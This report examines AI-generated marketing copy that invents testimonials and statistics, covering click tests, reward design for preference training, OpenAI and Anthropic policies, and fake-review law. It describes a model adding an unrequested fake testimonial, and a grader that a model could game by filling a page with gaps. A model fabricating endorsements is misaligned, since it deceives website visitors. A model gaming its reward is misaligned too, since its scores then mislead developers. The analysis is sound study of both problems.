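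The tests compared MarketingFM's ads with generic template ads, such as "Come find your favorite" followed by the search term. In the larger test, of 10,000 search terms, clicks rose by 8% on mobile and 9% on desktop. But the search engine also showed the new ads more often, by 8% on mobile and 12% on desktop. The share of viewers who clicked hardly changed, and the small difference could be due to chance. The paper's abstract describes the 9% as a higher click-through rate, but the results table gives it as the rise in total clicks.

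Evidence is mixed on whether fabrication helps persuade people. Yang cites work by Durmus and others in which fabricated content was often more persuasive, but the political conversations and sales pitches described earlier gave little sign that it helps.

How much grounding weakens the copy probably depends largely on how many facts are available. Each Zillow listing has up to 95 fields, and a system can nearly always find something true and attractive among them. Hourfold has a handful of facts and no track record. Grounding should do little harm to an established product's copy, but a new product has to go without the social proof that its competitors really have. This puts the new product at a disadvantage, though the lack of social proof is also accurate information for the buyer.

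### Rewarding the gap without filling the page with gaps

If developers give the grader the brief during preference training, it can check every claim instead of one quote in ten. They still need to design the reward carefully, because a model can exploit it.

Suppose a grader gives one point for each fact from the brief that the page uses and deducts one for each unsupported specific detail. The table shows the scores of four possible pages for the original Hourfold brief, with and without an extra half point for each marked gap.

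| Page | Facts used | Gaps | Unsupported specifics | Score, nothing for gaps | Score, half a point per gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original page | 2 | 1 | 5 | −3 | −2.5 |
| Honest page | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Page full of brackets | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Pure puffery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding gaps clearly gives the highest score to the page full of brackets, although nobody could use it. Without the point for using facts, pure puffery would tie with the honest page. A workable reward would probably give no points for gaps, deduct points for unsupported specifics, and score the page's quality separately. These results come from arithmetic on an invented example, and no published training run seems to have tried such a reward on marketing copy.

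The closest results come from factual questions and from narrower systems. GPT-5-mini's readiness to decline questions, mentioned earlier, suggests that models can learn to leave blanks. But when the AI Realtor researchers trained a model on descriptions by human realtors, it became less faithful to the listings than models that had only received instructions. Yang suggests that it had lost its tendency to copy facts from its prompt. Many businesses would like a model trained on their own past copy, but this result gives them a reason to hesitate, because old copy doesn't include the evidence for its claims.

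In the Capital One project, Purpura and colleagues built what may be a better kind of training data. They had a model insert a violation into a marketing draft, changing as little else as possible, and then remove it. The two versions share a style and length, so a model trained on them can't rely on those surface clues. They used the pairs to train checkers, but developers could make similar pairs to train models that write copy. For example, two Hourfold pages could differ only in Maria Jensen's quote, with the honest page marked as the better answer.

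### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One aim in the *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent serious harm to "users or others". That would include people who read the copy, but an invented testimonial for a scheduling app may not count as serious harm.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises would apply if a founder falsely told the model that Hourfold had 10,000 customers. On the original page, the model added the false claim to a true premise.

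Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that it plays a crucial role in training the company's Claude models. Its high standards of honesty apply only to sincere statements. They don't cover persuasive writing that a user has asked for or, as the blogger thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, playing devil's advocate. The constitution also expects Claude not to deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for.

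These two provisions conflict over Maria Jensen's quote. It isn't a lie to the founder, who asked for a persuasive draft, but it would deceive visitors to the website. A model that followed the second provision would leave the quote out or mark it as a sample, since it can't count on the founder to replace it.

Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Both shop studies used models that predate the 2026 documents, so they can't show whether the current rules make a difference. Running the original Hourfold brief a few hundred times on current models would be a cheap way to find out.

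### Who answers for the testimonial?

In the United States, the consumer review rule described earlier has been in force since October 2024. It covers both creating and publishing a testimonial from someone who doesn't exist, and it makes no exception for text from a language model. Civil penalties require actual knowledge, or circumstances from which a court can fairly infer it. The Hourfold founder's brief would be evidence of that knowledge, because the founder wrote in it that the app has no customers.

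The rule doesn't cover the 37%. An invented statistic falls under the general ban on deceptive advertising instead.

The FTC's endorsement guides say that advertising agencies and similar intermediaries may also be liable for their part in creating or spreading deceptive endorsements. The liability of the company behind the writing tool is less clear now that the FTC has withdrawn its order against Rytr. Even if it had stood, that order wouldn't have settled who is responsible for a testimonial that a model added without being asked.

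The United Kingdom has banned fake consumer reviews since April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The ban covers writing them, commissioning them and offering services that help others do so. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide without going to court that a firm has broken the law, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Since May 2022, European Union countries have had to apply a similar ban on traders submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote a product. An older EU rule prohibits false claims that a public or private body has approved or endorsed a product, which would include an endorsement attributed to an invented institute.

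The British and EU bans on fake reviews protect consumers, but Hourfold sells to workplaces such as dental practices. Separate, less specific rules on misleading advertising protect business customers in both places. A founder who invents Maria Jensen for a business audience may therefore escape the outright ban but still break the law.
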